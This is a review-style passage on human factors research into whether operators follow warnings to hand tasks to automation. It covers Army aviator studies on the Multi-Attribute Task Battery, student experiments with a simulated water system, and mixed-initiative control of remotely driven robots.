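# Whether operators follow warnings to switch to full automation

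## What a warning to switch to full automation is and how following it is measured

In many jobs, a person can do a task by hand or leave it to a machine. Some systems give a switch warning, a signal that tells the operator to hand all or part of a task to automation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, test whether operators follow these warnings, and many of their experiments use simulated flying or driving.

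In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave warnings like this to 24 US Army aviators doing four tasks on one screen. The aviators steered a drifting circle back to the middle of a grid, put out lights as they came on, listened for a callsign on the radio and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. Four switches, one for each task, were in the lower left corner of the screen. When a running estimate of an aviator's workload crossed an upper limit, one of the switches turned red. In the simplest version of the display, this was the only warning. Nothing more happened unless the aviator pressed the switch, and until then the aviator had to keep doing all four tasks.

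"Full automation" here means the full automation of a single task. When an aviator presses the switch for the fuel tanks, the automation takes over the whole fuel task, and the other three tasks are unaffected.

### Who makes the switch

A level of automation is a step on a scale that runs from the person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it. The most familiar scale is the one for cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* describes it as having six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions but needs a person to take over outside them. At Level 5, it never needs a person to take over. The aviators' screen has only two settings for each task, manual and fully automated.

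A scale of levels doesn't specify who changes the level. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, call automation static if the division of work stays fixed until someone changes it, as with an ordinary autopilot that a pilot turns on and off. With adaptable automation, the operator chooses the level as the situation requires. They point out that this adds a task for a pilot who may already have too many. With adaptive automation, the machine raises or lowers the level based on the operator's measured state (heart rate, brain activity, eye movements) or the situation (such as the phase of flight or a falling score).

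Adaptable and adaptive automation can look similar from outside. In the driving simulator experiment in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, the steering response changed in the same way either because the driver pressed a button (adaptable) or because the car reached a certain stretch of road (adaptive).

The red switch falls between those two. The system detects that a change is due, as in adaptive automation, but the operator has to make it. This is advised switching, which Vogl and colleagues call a "voluntary handoff". In automatic switching, their "forced handoff", the system makes the change without the operator's approval, and the aviators in their experiment could not reverse it. It makes sense to ask whether people follow the warning only in advised switching, because only there can they disregard it.

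### The signal that runs the other way

Far more research exists on the takeover request, a signal for a person to take control back from automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these requests, all about cars. Usually, the car is driving itself, perhaps while the driver watches a video, when it reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over. Takeover time is the interval from that signal to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The review cites a collection of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

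Results on takeover requests in cars should be applied to switch warnings with care. A driver who ignores a takeover request is in a car whose automation has reached its limit. The driver can hardly refuse, so Liang and colleagues organise their review around how long drivers take to respond, how long the car gives them and whether that is enough. They give little attention to whether the driver agrees with the request, which comes up, for instance, when someone mistakes a very early request for a false alarm. An operator who ignores a switch warning simply continues by hand, perhaps badly, perhaps rather well. The driver has also lost touch with the road and has to work out what is happening, while the operator has been doing the task all along and has little attention to spare. Findings about the signal itself, such as whether people notice a sound when they miss a light, are probably the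 most applicable to switch warnings, and findings about willingness to respond are probably the least.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) sorts changes of control into six types by whether the change is required, who initiates it and who is in control afterwards. This separates switches to automation from switches back to the driver. A takeover request produces a change that the automation initiates and that leaves the driver in control. Advised switching to automation fits the scheme less neatly, because the machine suggests the change and the driver makes it. The scheme also covers only changes that take place, so it leaves out warnings that the driver considers and rejects.

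### Four steps from warning to switch

To follow the red switch, the aviator has to notice the colour, understand what it means, decide that handing over the task is a good idea, and move the mouse to the switch before the warning ends. In this display, red means "give this task away" and green means "take it back", but a newcomer could easily read them the other way round.

Researchers divide the response to takeover requests in much the same way, into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* also distinguishes between noticing and understanding changes of mode between an operator and a robot, because an operator who detects a change without understanding it can end up working against the robot.

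The steps multiply. Take a purely hypothetical system whose operators understand every warning that they notice. They notice 90% of the warnings, accept 60% of those and carry out 90% of the accepted switches in time. The share of warnings followed is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.486, or about 49%. Other sets of invented figures lead to exactly the same result:

| Hypothetical fault | Noticed | Accepted, of those noticed | Done in time, of those accepted | Followed |
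|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators disagree with the advice | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| Operators miss the signal | 54% | 100% | 90% | 49% |
| Operators run out of time | 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% |

A designer who knew only the last column might well fit a brighter warning light. If nobody ever missed the new light, the share of warnings followed would rise from 49% to 90% where operators had been missing the signal, but only to 54% where they disagreed with the advice.

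### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The aviators' four tasks come from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation that Comstock and Arnegard created at NASA. Laboratories have used it for some thirty years, partly because people who cannot fly can learn it easily. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the Army's version and what its automation does with each subtask.

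In system monitoring, four lights come on at intervals and the operator presses the matching joystick button before time runs out. The automation always presses the right button but does so late, and the experimenter sets how late by choosing a reliability between 0 and 100:

waiting time = time limit − (reliability × time limit ÷ 100)

With a limit of five seconds and a reliability of 80, the automation waits one second, which the program scores as 80 out of 100. The communications task works the same way. Recorded voices read out instructions, and the operator answers only those for the right callsign by setting a radio, a channel and a frequency. The automation enters all three correctly after a delay.

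In the tracking task, the operator uses a joystick to hold a drifting circle on target. The automation keeps the circle at a fairly constant distance from the target, which is larger when reliability is low. The resource management task has six fuel tanks and eight pumps. The operator has to keep the two main tanks near 2,000 units while they drain and while pumps shut off or fail. The automation lets the levels drift until one tank passes a limit, then runs whatever pumps it can to bring them back.

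The versions of the battery differ in what they can automate. NASA's original could automate tracking and resource management, but its successor, MATB-II, can automate only tracking. A switch warning in MATB-II can therefore apply only to tracking, even if the study's title implies more. The US Air Force, Tennessee State University and OpenMATB versions can automate all four subtasks, like the Army's.

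The Army's program has a second way to give the warning. If the operator's score on a subtask falls below a threshold, the panel behind that subtask's switch blinks red until the average score recovers. An operator who sees the blinking can stop it by trying harder, without touching the switch. The warning then counts as not followed, even though the operator responded to it.

### What researchers measure

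The most direct measure is the acceptance rate, the share of warnings after which the operator makes the switch within the time allowed. Calculating it requires a log of every warning and every press, and a time limit for counting a press as a response to a warning. A long limit may include presses the operator would have made anyway, while a short one may count slow acceptances as refusals. Even with a well-chosen limit, this method provides only the last column of the table above.

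In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) distinguished three measures of automation use in a study of 17 Army aviators on the same battery. They recorded compliance when an aviator turned automation on after a prompt, delegation when an aviator did so without one, and reliance as the total time that automation was on. They analysed what made compliance more likely but gave no overall compliance rate. The study of 24 aviators gives no count of accepted suggestions either, although the software records the state of every switch throughout.

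Response time, from the warning to the press, can show whether operators switch soon enough for the automation to help. But it can be measured only when operators follow the warning, so it leaves out the warnings they didn't follow, which a designer would most like to know about. A long response time is also ambiguous, because the operator may have seen the warning late or seen it at once and hesitated.

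Many studies report the share of time that a task is automated. This is a good measure of how much work the machine did but a poor measure of how often operators follow warnings. For example, two operators might each get ten warnings in ten minutes. The first accepts one warning after the first minute, leaves the automation on and ignores the other nine warnings. The task is then automated 90% of the time, although the operator followed only 10% of the warnings. The second operator follows every warning but takes the task back after thirty seconds each time, so the task is automated only 50% of the time.

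Unprompted switching makes time automated even harder to interpret. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, the counts for each subtask add up to 68, which matches 17 aviators flying four trials each. Aviators turned the automation on without a prompt in 59 of the 68 for resource management, 51 for tracking, 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Under automatic switching, time automated is even less informative about the operator, because the system sets it.

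Eye tracking can help show whether an operator noticed the warning, which is the first of the four steps. An operator who never looked near the switch while it was red probably missed the warning, although people can notice a colour change out of the corner of the eye. Looking at the switch is weaker evidence that the operator noticed the warning, since people can look at a thing without taking it in. In the study of 24 aviators, Vogl and colleagues used dwell time, meaning how long the eyes rest on one part of the display, to judge trust. The more an aviator watched a subtask that the automation was already doing, the lower the trust they inferred. This measures behaviour after a switch, so it cannot show whether anyone saw the warning.

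The remaining method is to ask operators. In the same study, the simulation froze at intervals, the screen went white, and the aviator answered questions such as which tasks had been automated during the last round. The answers show whether the operator understood the state of the system, but not whether he or she saw a particular warning or why he or she declined it. To learn that, a researcher has to ask about the warning specifically, and soon, before the operator remembers the reasons as neater than they were.

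Trust questionnaires are easier to give but seem to be a poor substitute for measuring what operators do. Ranes and colleagues asked their aviators about trust in automation before the session and after each trial, and neither set of answers predicted whether the aviators complied with prompts or how long they left the automation on. With 17 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest link but should have found a strong one.

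### When refusing is the right answer

All of these measures treat following the warning as the outcome to explain, which makes it easy to assume that following it is desirable. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the terms the field uses to avoid this assumption. Use is the operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly after false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for the effect on the people working with it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that both misuse and disuse are common.

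Refusing a warning is disuse only if the automation would have done better. In the study of 24 aviators, it often might not have, because Vogl and colleagues set the automation to score about 80% on three of the subtasks and 85% on tracking so that handing everything over would not always be the best choice. Suppose an aviator is tracking at 90%. Pressing the red switch lowers the tracking score by five points, so it helps overall only if the freed attention adds more than five points elsewhere. If the other three subtasks are going well, the aviator who leaves the switch alone has made the better decision, but it still counts as a failure to follow in the acceptance rate.

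## Experiments that compare advising operators to switch with switching for them

When a system detects that an operator is overloaded, it can advise a switch to automation and wait, or make the switch itself. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) describes whether the operator or the system starts the automation as an important design decision.

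Advising operators to switch gives them one more thing to read and decide on when they have the least attention to spare. Automatic switching removes that decision, but operators may not realise that control of a task has changed, and they may have no way to refuse a switch that makes things worse.

Two laboratory studies, one with students and one with Army aviators, directly compare advising operators to switch with switching for them. Neither reports how often operators accepted the advice, so the evidence on whether they followed it is indirect and consists mainly of how long the automation was on. Some experiments on remotely driven robots provide a different kind of evidence, because the software makes the switch but the operator can undo it, which amounts to refusing it afterward.

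### Students running an invented water system

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes two experiments for NASA's Langley Research Center. Kaber and Riley (1999) had found that performance on a secondary task was an effective cue for moving work between a person and a computer. Montgomery wanted to know which performance measures made the best cue and who should move the work.

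Students at Bradley University ran a simulated water system with three tasks on one screen. The main task was to keep the water levels in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units while water drained at random. If a level went 20 units past either limit, the system shut down for an emergency reset. The students also had to click on a bar when it turned red and press a key when any of four gauges rose above 75. Only the gauge task had an automatic mode, in which the computer monitored all four gauges and the student could ignore them.

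In the first experiment, 17 students did this without any advice. In one condition, they decided for themselves when to automate the gauges. In the others, the computer automated the gauges when performance fell below a set standard and sounded a tone to signal the switch. When the students decided, they had the gauges automated for an average of 18.7 display updates per run (the screen showed new values at each update). They did not use the automation reliably more when the main task was hard than when it was easy, which gives some support for prompting them. When the computer turned the automation on, the average was 52.9 updates if the student had to turn it off and 30.1 if the computer also turned it off.

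Students made more mode errors when the computer switched for them. A mode error is an action that fits a mode the system is no longer in, in this case pressing a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges. These errors happened on 1.4% of automated updates when the students had made the switch themselves, 6.1% when the computer had made it, and 9.4% when the computer switched in both directions.

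The second experiment, with 18 students, added advised switching. A tone signalled that the student should automate the gauges. If the student ignored it and performance stayed poor, the small mode display changed colour with later signals, from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. The system also signalled when to resume manual control of the gauges.

| Who made the switch | Updates with gauges automated | Gauge alarms dealt with | Time to click the red bar |
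|---|---|---|---|
| Student, unprompted | 20.5 | 86% | 1.39 s |
| Student, after a signal | 39.4 | 90% | 1.31 s |
| Computer (student switched back) | 62.8 | 95% | 1.19 s |

Students had the gauges automated for nearly twice as long with the signals as when nothing prompted them, so they almost certainly followed some of the signals. The ratio of the last two rows of the table (39.4 to 62.8, or about 63%) is not a reliable estimate of how many they followed, because students who got advice also got a signal to take the gauges back. Students under automatic switching got no such reminder and may have left the automation running.

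The first experiment gives a rough idea of how much the reminder matters. Montgomery gives each condition's points twice, the second time with 8.4 points added for every automated update, so dividing the difference between the two totals by 8.4 gives the number of automated updates. Under the performance standard that the second experiment also used, the gauges were automated for about 60 updates when the student had to switch back and about 48 when the computer did it. Nobody could refuse to switch in the first experiment, so refusals don't explain this difference of 12 updates. In the second experiment, the gap between advised and automatic switching was 23 updates. Perhaps half of that gap, then, comes from students taking the gauges back on time and the other half from signals that they ignored or followed late. This estimate is only weak evidence because it compares different students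 on slightly different tasks. A count of how often the display reached red would have answered the question, but Montgomery doesn't give one.

The scoring also gave the students a good reason not to switch to automation. They earned 20 points for each gauge alarm they dealt with by hand and nothing for those the computer handled. An alarm came up on about 42% of updates, so a student who caught them all would give up about 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 points for every update spent in automation. Over thirty updates, the loss would be about the same as the 250 points deducted for an emergency reset. Montgomery had told the students that they could earn more by handling the gauges themselves, provided they avoided resets and missed few alarms.

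Switching could have freed the students' attention for the reservoirs, but the automation seems to have helped very little there. In the first experiment, students whose gauges were automated for longer did better only on the gauges and the red bar, not on the reservoirs. Unprompted students averaged 1,714 points, against 1,367 for students who were switched automatically under the standard that triggered switching most readily. When Montgomery recalculated the points to give credit for the computer's work, the unprompted students no longer came first. In the second experiment, the same correction removed every significant difference in points between the methods.

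So these students followed some of the advice even though the task rewarded them for ignoring it. They might well have been more willing to follow it if the scoring had been neutral.

Montgomery also argues that advice helps people keep track of who is doing what. In the first experiment, mode errors were more common when the computer switched in both directions than when it switched only to automation. In the second, students who switched in both directions themselves after a signal made no more mode errors than students for whom the computer switched to automation. The argument is plausible, but it depends on comparing two groups of students who did slightly different tasks, because the second experiment had no condition in which the computer switched in both directions.

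### Army aviators with and without an explanation

Vogl and colleagues compared the two approaches with 24 professional aviators, who had flown an average of about 2,590 hours. Each had to reach 60% on all four subtasks in training, then flew four ten-minute blocks in an order that varied between aviators. Two blocks used advised switching and two used automatic switching. In one block of each pair, an extra panel on the right of the screen showed the limits at which the system would act and the aviator's workload, as estimated by a computer model of the tasks in progress. The panel also let the aviator change, to some extent, how the system made its decisions.

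The table gives the most relevant averages. Perception, comprehension and projection are scores from 0 to 1 on questions that the aviators answered while the simulation was frozen. Perception questions were about the current state of the screen, such as which lights were on. Comprehension questions were about matters such as which subtasks had been automated in the last round. Projection questions were about the near future, such as how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

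| | Advised, panel hidden | Advised, panel shown | Automatic, panel hidden | Automatic, panel shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time automated | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Communications score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| System monitoring score | 66.6 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Perception | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
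| Projection | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Dwell time on the automated fuel task | 12.4% | 13.6% | 18.0% | 33.3% |

#### How long the automation was on

Without a count of accepted suggestions, the first row is the closest thing to evidence on whether the aviators followed the warnings. In that row, advised and automatic switching did not differ significantly (p = .475). In Montgomery's experiment, by contrast, automatic switching kept the gauges automated for much longer than advice did. The rules for switching back may explain why the results differ. Montgomery's students had to end the automation themselves and often didn't, whereas in the aviators' automatic blocks the system both took over each subtask and returned it.

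The first row can't be used as an acceptance rate, however. With the panel hidden, automation was on for 6% of the time when the system controlled it and 15% when the aviators did. If the aviators had turned automation on only when the system suggested it, and had taken each subtask back when the switch turned green, the second figure should have been about equal to the first or lower. (The figures could still have differed somewhat, because the suggestions depended on workload, which depended on what the aviators had already handed over.) Some aviators must have left the automation on after the system suggested taking the task back, or turned it on without a suggestion.

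Aviators differed widely in how much of the time they had automation on when they were advised to switch. In the advised blocks with the panel hidden, the average was 0.15 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 0.28. In the automatic blocks with the panel hidden, the standard deviation was 0.06. Since nobody can have automation on for less than 0% of the time, a spread as wide as 0.28 around 0.15 means that most aviators were well below the average and a few were far above it. For example, if four aviators had automation on for 80% of the time and another twenty for 2%, the average would be 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.30, close to what Vogl and colleagues found. The model's workload estimates show the same pattern, with a spread five to seven times as wide under advised switching as under automatic switching.

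If the real group resembled the invented one, a few aviators may have handed a great deal over to the automation and the rest almost nothing. The average would not describe either group, so whether "operators" follow the warning is slightly the wrong question.

The last figure in the first row is also odd. When the system did all the switching, the share of time automation was on rose from 0.06 without the panel to 0.14 with it, although showing the panel should have made no difference. One possible reason is that the aviators used the panel's controls to make the system step in more readily, but Vogl and colleagues don't test this. If this explanation is right, comparing the panel with no panel mixes the effect of an explanation with the effect of being able to adjust the system.

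#### What advised switching improved

The clearest benefit of advised switching was in the communications task, where the aviators scored about 69 on average with advised switching and 44 with automatic switching (p < .001). The automation was set to score about 80, so poor performance by the automation can't explain the low score under automatic switching. Vogl and colleagues attribute the low score to disrupted coordination. Answering a radio call takes several steps, and an aviator could lose a call if control of the task switched halfway through, although the study doesn't look at individual calls.

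Comprehension was also better with advised switching, at 0.84 against 0.64 with automatic switching. This result is less impressive than it looks, because one of the comprehension questions was easier with advised switching. The question was which subtasks had been automated in the last round. Aviators who pressed the switches themselves only had to remember what they had done, and those who ignored every warning could just answer "none". Under automatic switching, aviators had to notice what the system had done. Advised switching probably does give people a better idea of what the automation is doing, but partly because the automation does nothing unless they switch it on.

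Advised switching did worse, however, on two other measures of awareness. Perception scores were lower (0.56 against 0.64), and the aviators' eyes returned to the tracking task less often, which Vogl and colleagues treat as a sign of poorer awareness. Both differences remained significant after they corrected for testing many measures at once. But they write in their discussion that the aviators' eyes returned more often with advised switching, which is the opposite of what their averages show. The lower perception score fits the idea that advice takes up attention, since an aviator who is deciding whether to press a red switch isn't looking at the lights.

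#### The conflict over the explanatory panel

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel made the work harder. They write that it reduced multitasking efficiency and system monitoring, and that aviators were better at projection without it. But their averages for all three measures were better with the panel. Multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, the system monitoring score was 67.5 with it and 65.2 without, and projection was 0.63 with it and 0.29 without.

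The most likely explanation is a mix-up over signs. For the workload analysis, the researchers reversed the sign of every measure on which a high score is good, so that a higher number would always mean a heavier workload. An efficiency of 0.83 became −0.83, and one of 0.62 became −0.62. The higher of these two numbers, −0.62, therefore represents the heavier workload, and it comes from a block without the panel.

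They then looked for the weighted combination of measures that best separated the blocks with the panel from the blocks without it. Multitasking efficiency and system monitoring had large positive weights, and the blocks without the panel scored high on this combination. Vogl and colleagues took this to mean that efficiency was high without the panel. That would be correct for the original scores, but with the reversed scores it means efficiency was low. They seem to have misread projection in a similar way. That measure had not been reversed, but its weight was negative, so the blocks without the panel scored high because projection in them was poor.

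Mislabelled columns in the table of averages wouldn't explain the conflict. Swapping the labels would make the projection averages match the written conclusions, but the comprehension averages would then contradict them, because the table and the conclusions currently agree that comprehension was better without the panel.

On a questionnaire that rates workload from 0 to 100, the aviators gave an average of 61 both with and without the panel. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened slightly less with the panel, but the difference wasn't reliable.

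Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding explanations by default in Army aircraft and showing them only in training or when a pilot asks, but their data don't support that. Apart from comprehension, the results tend to favour showing the panel, although the adjustable controls make it impossible to attribute this to the explanation alone. It is still unclear whether an explanation makes people more willing to follow a warning. Under advised switching, automation was on for less time with the panel than without it (0.09 against 0.15), but aviators varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

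#### Trust and where the aviators looked

The other main conclusion is that advised switching makes people trust automation more. The aviators' own ratings gave this little support. On a 1-to-7 trust questionnaire, they rated the automation's performance at about 4.2 after advised blocks and 4.0 after automatic ones. Neither this difference nor the one in how well they felt they understood the system was statistically significant. The conclusion is based mainly on dwell time, with less watching taken as a sign of more trust. Vogl and colleagues measured dwell time for all four subtasks, but only the result for the fuel task remained significant after correction, and only narrowly (p = .049).

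Even that result is hard to interpret, because the fuel task may have been automated for different lengths of time in different blocks. Vogl and colleagues define the measure as the proportion of dwell time spent monitoring a task while it was automated, which can be read in two ways.

The measure could be the share of all looking at the fuel task that fell within automated periods. If so, it would rise as those periods got longer, even if nobody's behaviour changed. An aviator who glanced at the fuel tanks every ten seconds throughout the block would score 10% if the task was automated for a tenth of the block and 30% if it was automated for three tenths. Trust would appear to have fallen, although the aviator looked at the tanks just as often. Checking for this would require knowing how long the fuel task alone was automated, but the study gives only one figure for all the subtasks together.

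It could instead mean the share of looking time during automated periods that went to the fuel task. This share doesn't grow with the length of the periods, but short periods can distort it. When the system takes over the fuel task without asking, the aviator needs a moment to see what has happened, while an aviator who has just pressed the switch already knows and has less reason to look. A five-second look is a quarter of a twenty-second period but about 4% of a two-minute one.

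Either way, aviators who never handed over the fuel task could distort the comparison. If their dwell time was entered as zero, they count as trusting the automation completely, when they may have refused every warning because they didn't trust it at all. Aviators can refuse only when switching is advised, so counting them this way would bias the comparison in favour of advice. Comparing dwell time over the first thirty seconds of each automated period, among aviators who had at least one such period in both kinds of block, would avoid most of these difficulties.

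### Robots whose software can switch by itself

People who drive robots by remote control face a similar choice between driving themselves and letting the robot take over. Some earlier robots suggested a change of mode and left the decision to the operator. But Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, point out that several studies of robots with switchable modes, including some in which the robot made suggestions, did not report how operators used the switching.

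Their own robot had two modes. In one, the operator drove it with a joypad while watching video from its camera. In the other, the operator clicked a point on a map and the robot drove there by itself, so the driving was fully automated but the choice of destination was not. Under what they call mixed-initiative control, the operator and the software could each change the mode at any time and reverse the other's changes.

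The software based its decision on how well the robot was progressing. A route planner worked out how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination if the map was accurate and nothing unexpected stood in the way. The software compared this with the robot's actual speed and smoothed the result so that brief stops wouldn't count:

error = planned speed − actual speed

smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

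In the first version, the software changed the mode whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving. If the robot stands still and the error stays at its maximum of 0.1, the smoothed error rises from zero and passes the limit at the twentieth reading. Chiou and colleagues chose the smoothing factor of 0.06 and the limit of 0.07 by replaying runs from an earlier experiment and finding the pair of values that best reproduced the human operators' switches.

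Even so, this version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced it with one that graded the error as small, medium or large, with some overlap between the grades, and switched only if the error was large and the robot wasn't reversing. A reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot, and it would be a bad idea to switch control partway through. Each time the software switched, the operator heard an alarm and a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and saw a notice on the screen.

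#### An early advantage that was partly practice

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points, false readings from the robot's laser sensor made its automatic driving worse. At others, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated shapes, which distracted them from driving. They finished in 374 seconds on average under mixed-initiative control and in 392 seconds when only the software could switch. The same people had taken 419 seconds in an earlier experiment in which only they could switch. They also rated the workload lower when the software could switch, and one explained that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful".

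The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the 16 people. When only the software could switch, about three switches were enough for the whole run. People who had switched often in the earlier experiment also switched often in this one (a correlation of .85). Much of the switching therefore seems to have been habit rather than a response to how the robot was doing.

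Chiou and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison. The operators had driven through the same maze seven months before, and the slowest times came from that first visit. A follow-up, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), avoided this problem by using separate groups. Ten people drove under mixed-initiative control and ten others did all the switching themselves, for five runs each. Both groups improved by about ten seconds, from 291 to 280 seconds when the operators did all the switching and from 292 to 282 under mixed-initiative control. The groups did not differ reliably at the start or the end. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin conclude that practice accounted for part of the earlier advantage.

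This may be because these operators needed little help. They already had the robot driving itself 70% to 85% of the time, and by the fifth run the software was making less than one switch per run. Software that can take over helps most when an operator is too busy to hand over control, and these operators usually had time to do it themselves.

#### When operator and software disagree

In their other experiment, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin used a real robot in an office building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the simulation, used it to search three areas for signs marking hazards and for stuffed animals representing victims (a meerkat for a live victim and a teddy bear for a dead one). After each area they had to sketch what they had found on a floor plan, and they couldn't drive the robot while sketching.

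| | Joypad only | Operator switches | Operator or software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Mode switches per run | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Of these, by the software | none | none | 3.4 |

Operators who could switch modes themselves were clearly faster than operators who had only the joypad. When the software could switch modes as well (mixed-initiative control), the time fell between the other two and didn't differ reliably from either.

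Chiou and colleagues think the reason was a conflict for control. The software measured progress only by speed along the planned route to the destination the operator had clicked on. But operators sometimes had other aims, such as driving up to a hazard sign to read it or edging through a doorway that a box had narrowed. Both counted as a failure to make progress, so the software switched to automatic driving, and the operator, who wasn't finished, switched straight back. After every switch the software had to wait a couple of seconds before making another, but this wasn't long enough to prevent the conflict, and the mode kept changing back and forth.

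The number of switches fits this account. Runs under mixed-initiative control had six more switches than runs in which only the operator could switch, and the software made 3.4 of the switches in the mixed-initiative runs. If operators had reversed every switch the software made and otherwise behaved as before, there would have been 6.8 extra switches. They may well have reversed most of them, but the paper doesn't count reversals. Such a count would approximate a refusal rate for automatic switches, which the experiments with students and aviators couldn't provide.

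Operators took longer to finish in runs where the software switched more often (a correlation of .68). The conflict may have slowed them down, but it is equally possible that operators who were already struggling triggered more switches. Twelve people are too few to separate the two explanations.

Many of the operators said they generally trusted the software because they had seen it make sensible switches. They also found it intrusive at times, and some thought it unnecessary when switching for themselves was so easy. An operator who takes back control to finish reading a sign is acting on information about the task that the software lacks, and doesn't necessarily distrust the automation. Chiou and colleagues propose, among other remedies, software that can infer what the operator is trying to do, and a negotiation step before control changes hands, so that an operator in the middle of a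 manoeuvre could refuse to give it up.

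## When the system warns and how often it is wrong

Switch warnings can be wrong in much the same way as the robots' software, which took over from operators who had slowed down on purpose. A warning system can't directly measure whether an operator would do better with help, so its designers have to choose something it can measure, such as a falling score, and set the limit that triggers a warning. These choices affect how early warnings come and how many are wrong.

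### Falling performance

A falling score is the easiest trigger to build, because the software often tracks the score already. But operators under pressure tend to protect the main task and neglect the side tasks, so their main-task score can stay high until they have no attention left. Montgomery therefore compared a trigger based on the main task alone with one that also used the side tasks.

In the simulated water system, the main-task trigger fired when a reservoir level left its permitted band. The joint trigger fired in that case and also when the student missed more than 10% of the gauge alarms or was slow to click the red bar on four display updates in a row. A click counted as slow if it took more than one standard deviation longer than the student's average.

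Requiring four slow clicks in a row screens out a lot of chance variation. If reaction times followed a bell curve and each was independent of the one before, about 16% would count as slow even when nothing was wrong, so a trigger that needed only one slow click would fire on about one update in six. Four in a row would occur by chance only about once in 1,600 tries (0.159⁴ ≈ 0.0006). Real reaction times drift, so slow ones cluster and four in a row are more likely than this, but the rule still helps. It also delays the warning until the student has been slow for four updates.

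The gauge limit was much stricter. Students who switched without prompting dealt with only 86% of the gauge alarms, so the average student was already over the 10% limit. This may be why, when the computer did the switching, the gauges were automatic for 55 updates per run with the joint trigger but only 28 with the main-task trigger. More gauge alarms were dealt with under the joint trigger (94% against 86%), but reservoir control was no better.

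Montgomery also tested whether the signal or switch should come as soon as performance crosses the limit or only after it keeps declining past the limit for two updates in a row. Waiting cut the time in automation from 57 updates to 45, while the share of gauge alarms dealt with barely fell (from 93.1% to 91.5%). Students also earned more points under the waiting rule, but the scoring favoured manual work. Emergency resets are better evidence, because the scoring bias doesn't affect the count. When students had to respond within a time limit, resets rose clearly with difficulty under the immediate rule and hardly at all under the waiting rule. But Montgomery tested many interactions, so this one could be a fluke.

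Waiting may also reduce rapid cycling, a problem specific to performance triggers. Automation takes over a task, the operator's scores recover, the system gives the task back, and the scores fall again. Montgomery warns that this cycling makes it hard for operators to keep track of the current mode.

### Estimated workload

A workload trigger is meant to fire before performance falls. Ideally, it would read the operator's state from physiological signals. Vogl and colleagues consider this impractical for now, because the signals are noisy and vary with the person and the situation, and models that classify them often fail to carry over to new operators. For their experiment with Army aviators, they used a computer model of the tasks as a stand-in:

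1. Before the experiment, they modelled all 192 possible combinations of subtasks in IMPRINT, a program that scores workload by how much simultaneous demands interfere with one another.
2. During each flight, the software assigned the score for whatever combination was in progress. The explanatory panel, when visible, plotted the scores for the last 10 seconds and a projection for the next 5.
3. When the workload score crossed an upper limit, the software picked the subtask whose automation should reduce workload most and, under advised switching, turned its switch red.
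4. When the score fell below a lower limit, a switch turned green.

The projection was unrealistically accurate because it came from the scenario file, which listed upcoming events. A system in a real cockpit would have to predict the next few seconds and would sometimes be wrong.

The model also bases its score only on the tasks, so two aviators with the same tasks in progress get the same score even if one is coping easily and the other is struggling. An aviator who feels fine when the switch turns red therefore has some reason to think the warning is wrong. The averages hint at this gap between the model's estimate and how aviators feel. The model's estimate of workload was higher under advised switching than under automatic switching (about 25 against 23), but the aviators' own ratings during the flights were slightly lower (5.1 against 5.5 on a ten-point scale). Neither difference was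 statistically significant.

The aviator may also be doing the subtask picked in step 3 better than the automation would, in which case the advice is bad even though the workload estimate is correct.

### Events and gaze

Some systems act at set points, such as the start of a landing. Montgomery notes that operators can predict these changes, which makes cycling and confusion less likely, but that the method is less useful in an emergency, when events don't follow the plan.

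A system can also combine events with a measure of what the operator has already seen. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) tested such a trigger with students who supervised five simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets in straight lines, and the students had to steer them around 18 circular hazards, one of which jumped to a new place every four seconds. When a drone reached its target, the student had to find an object in a photograph and couldn't steer any drone until the search was over.

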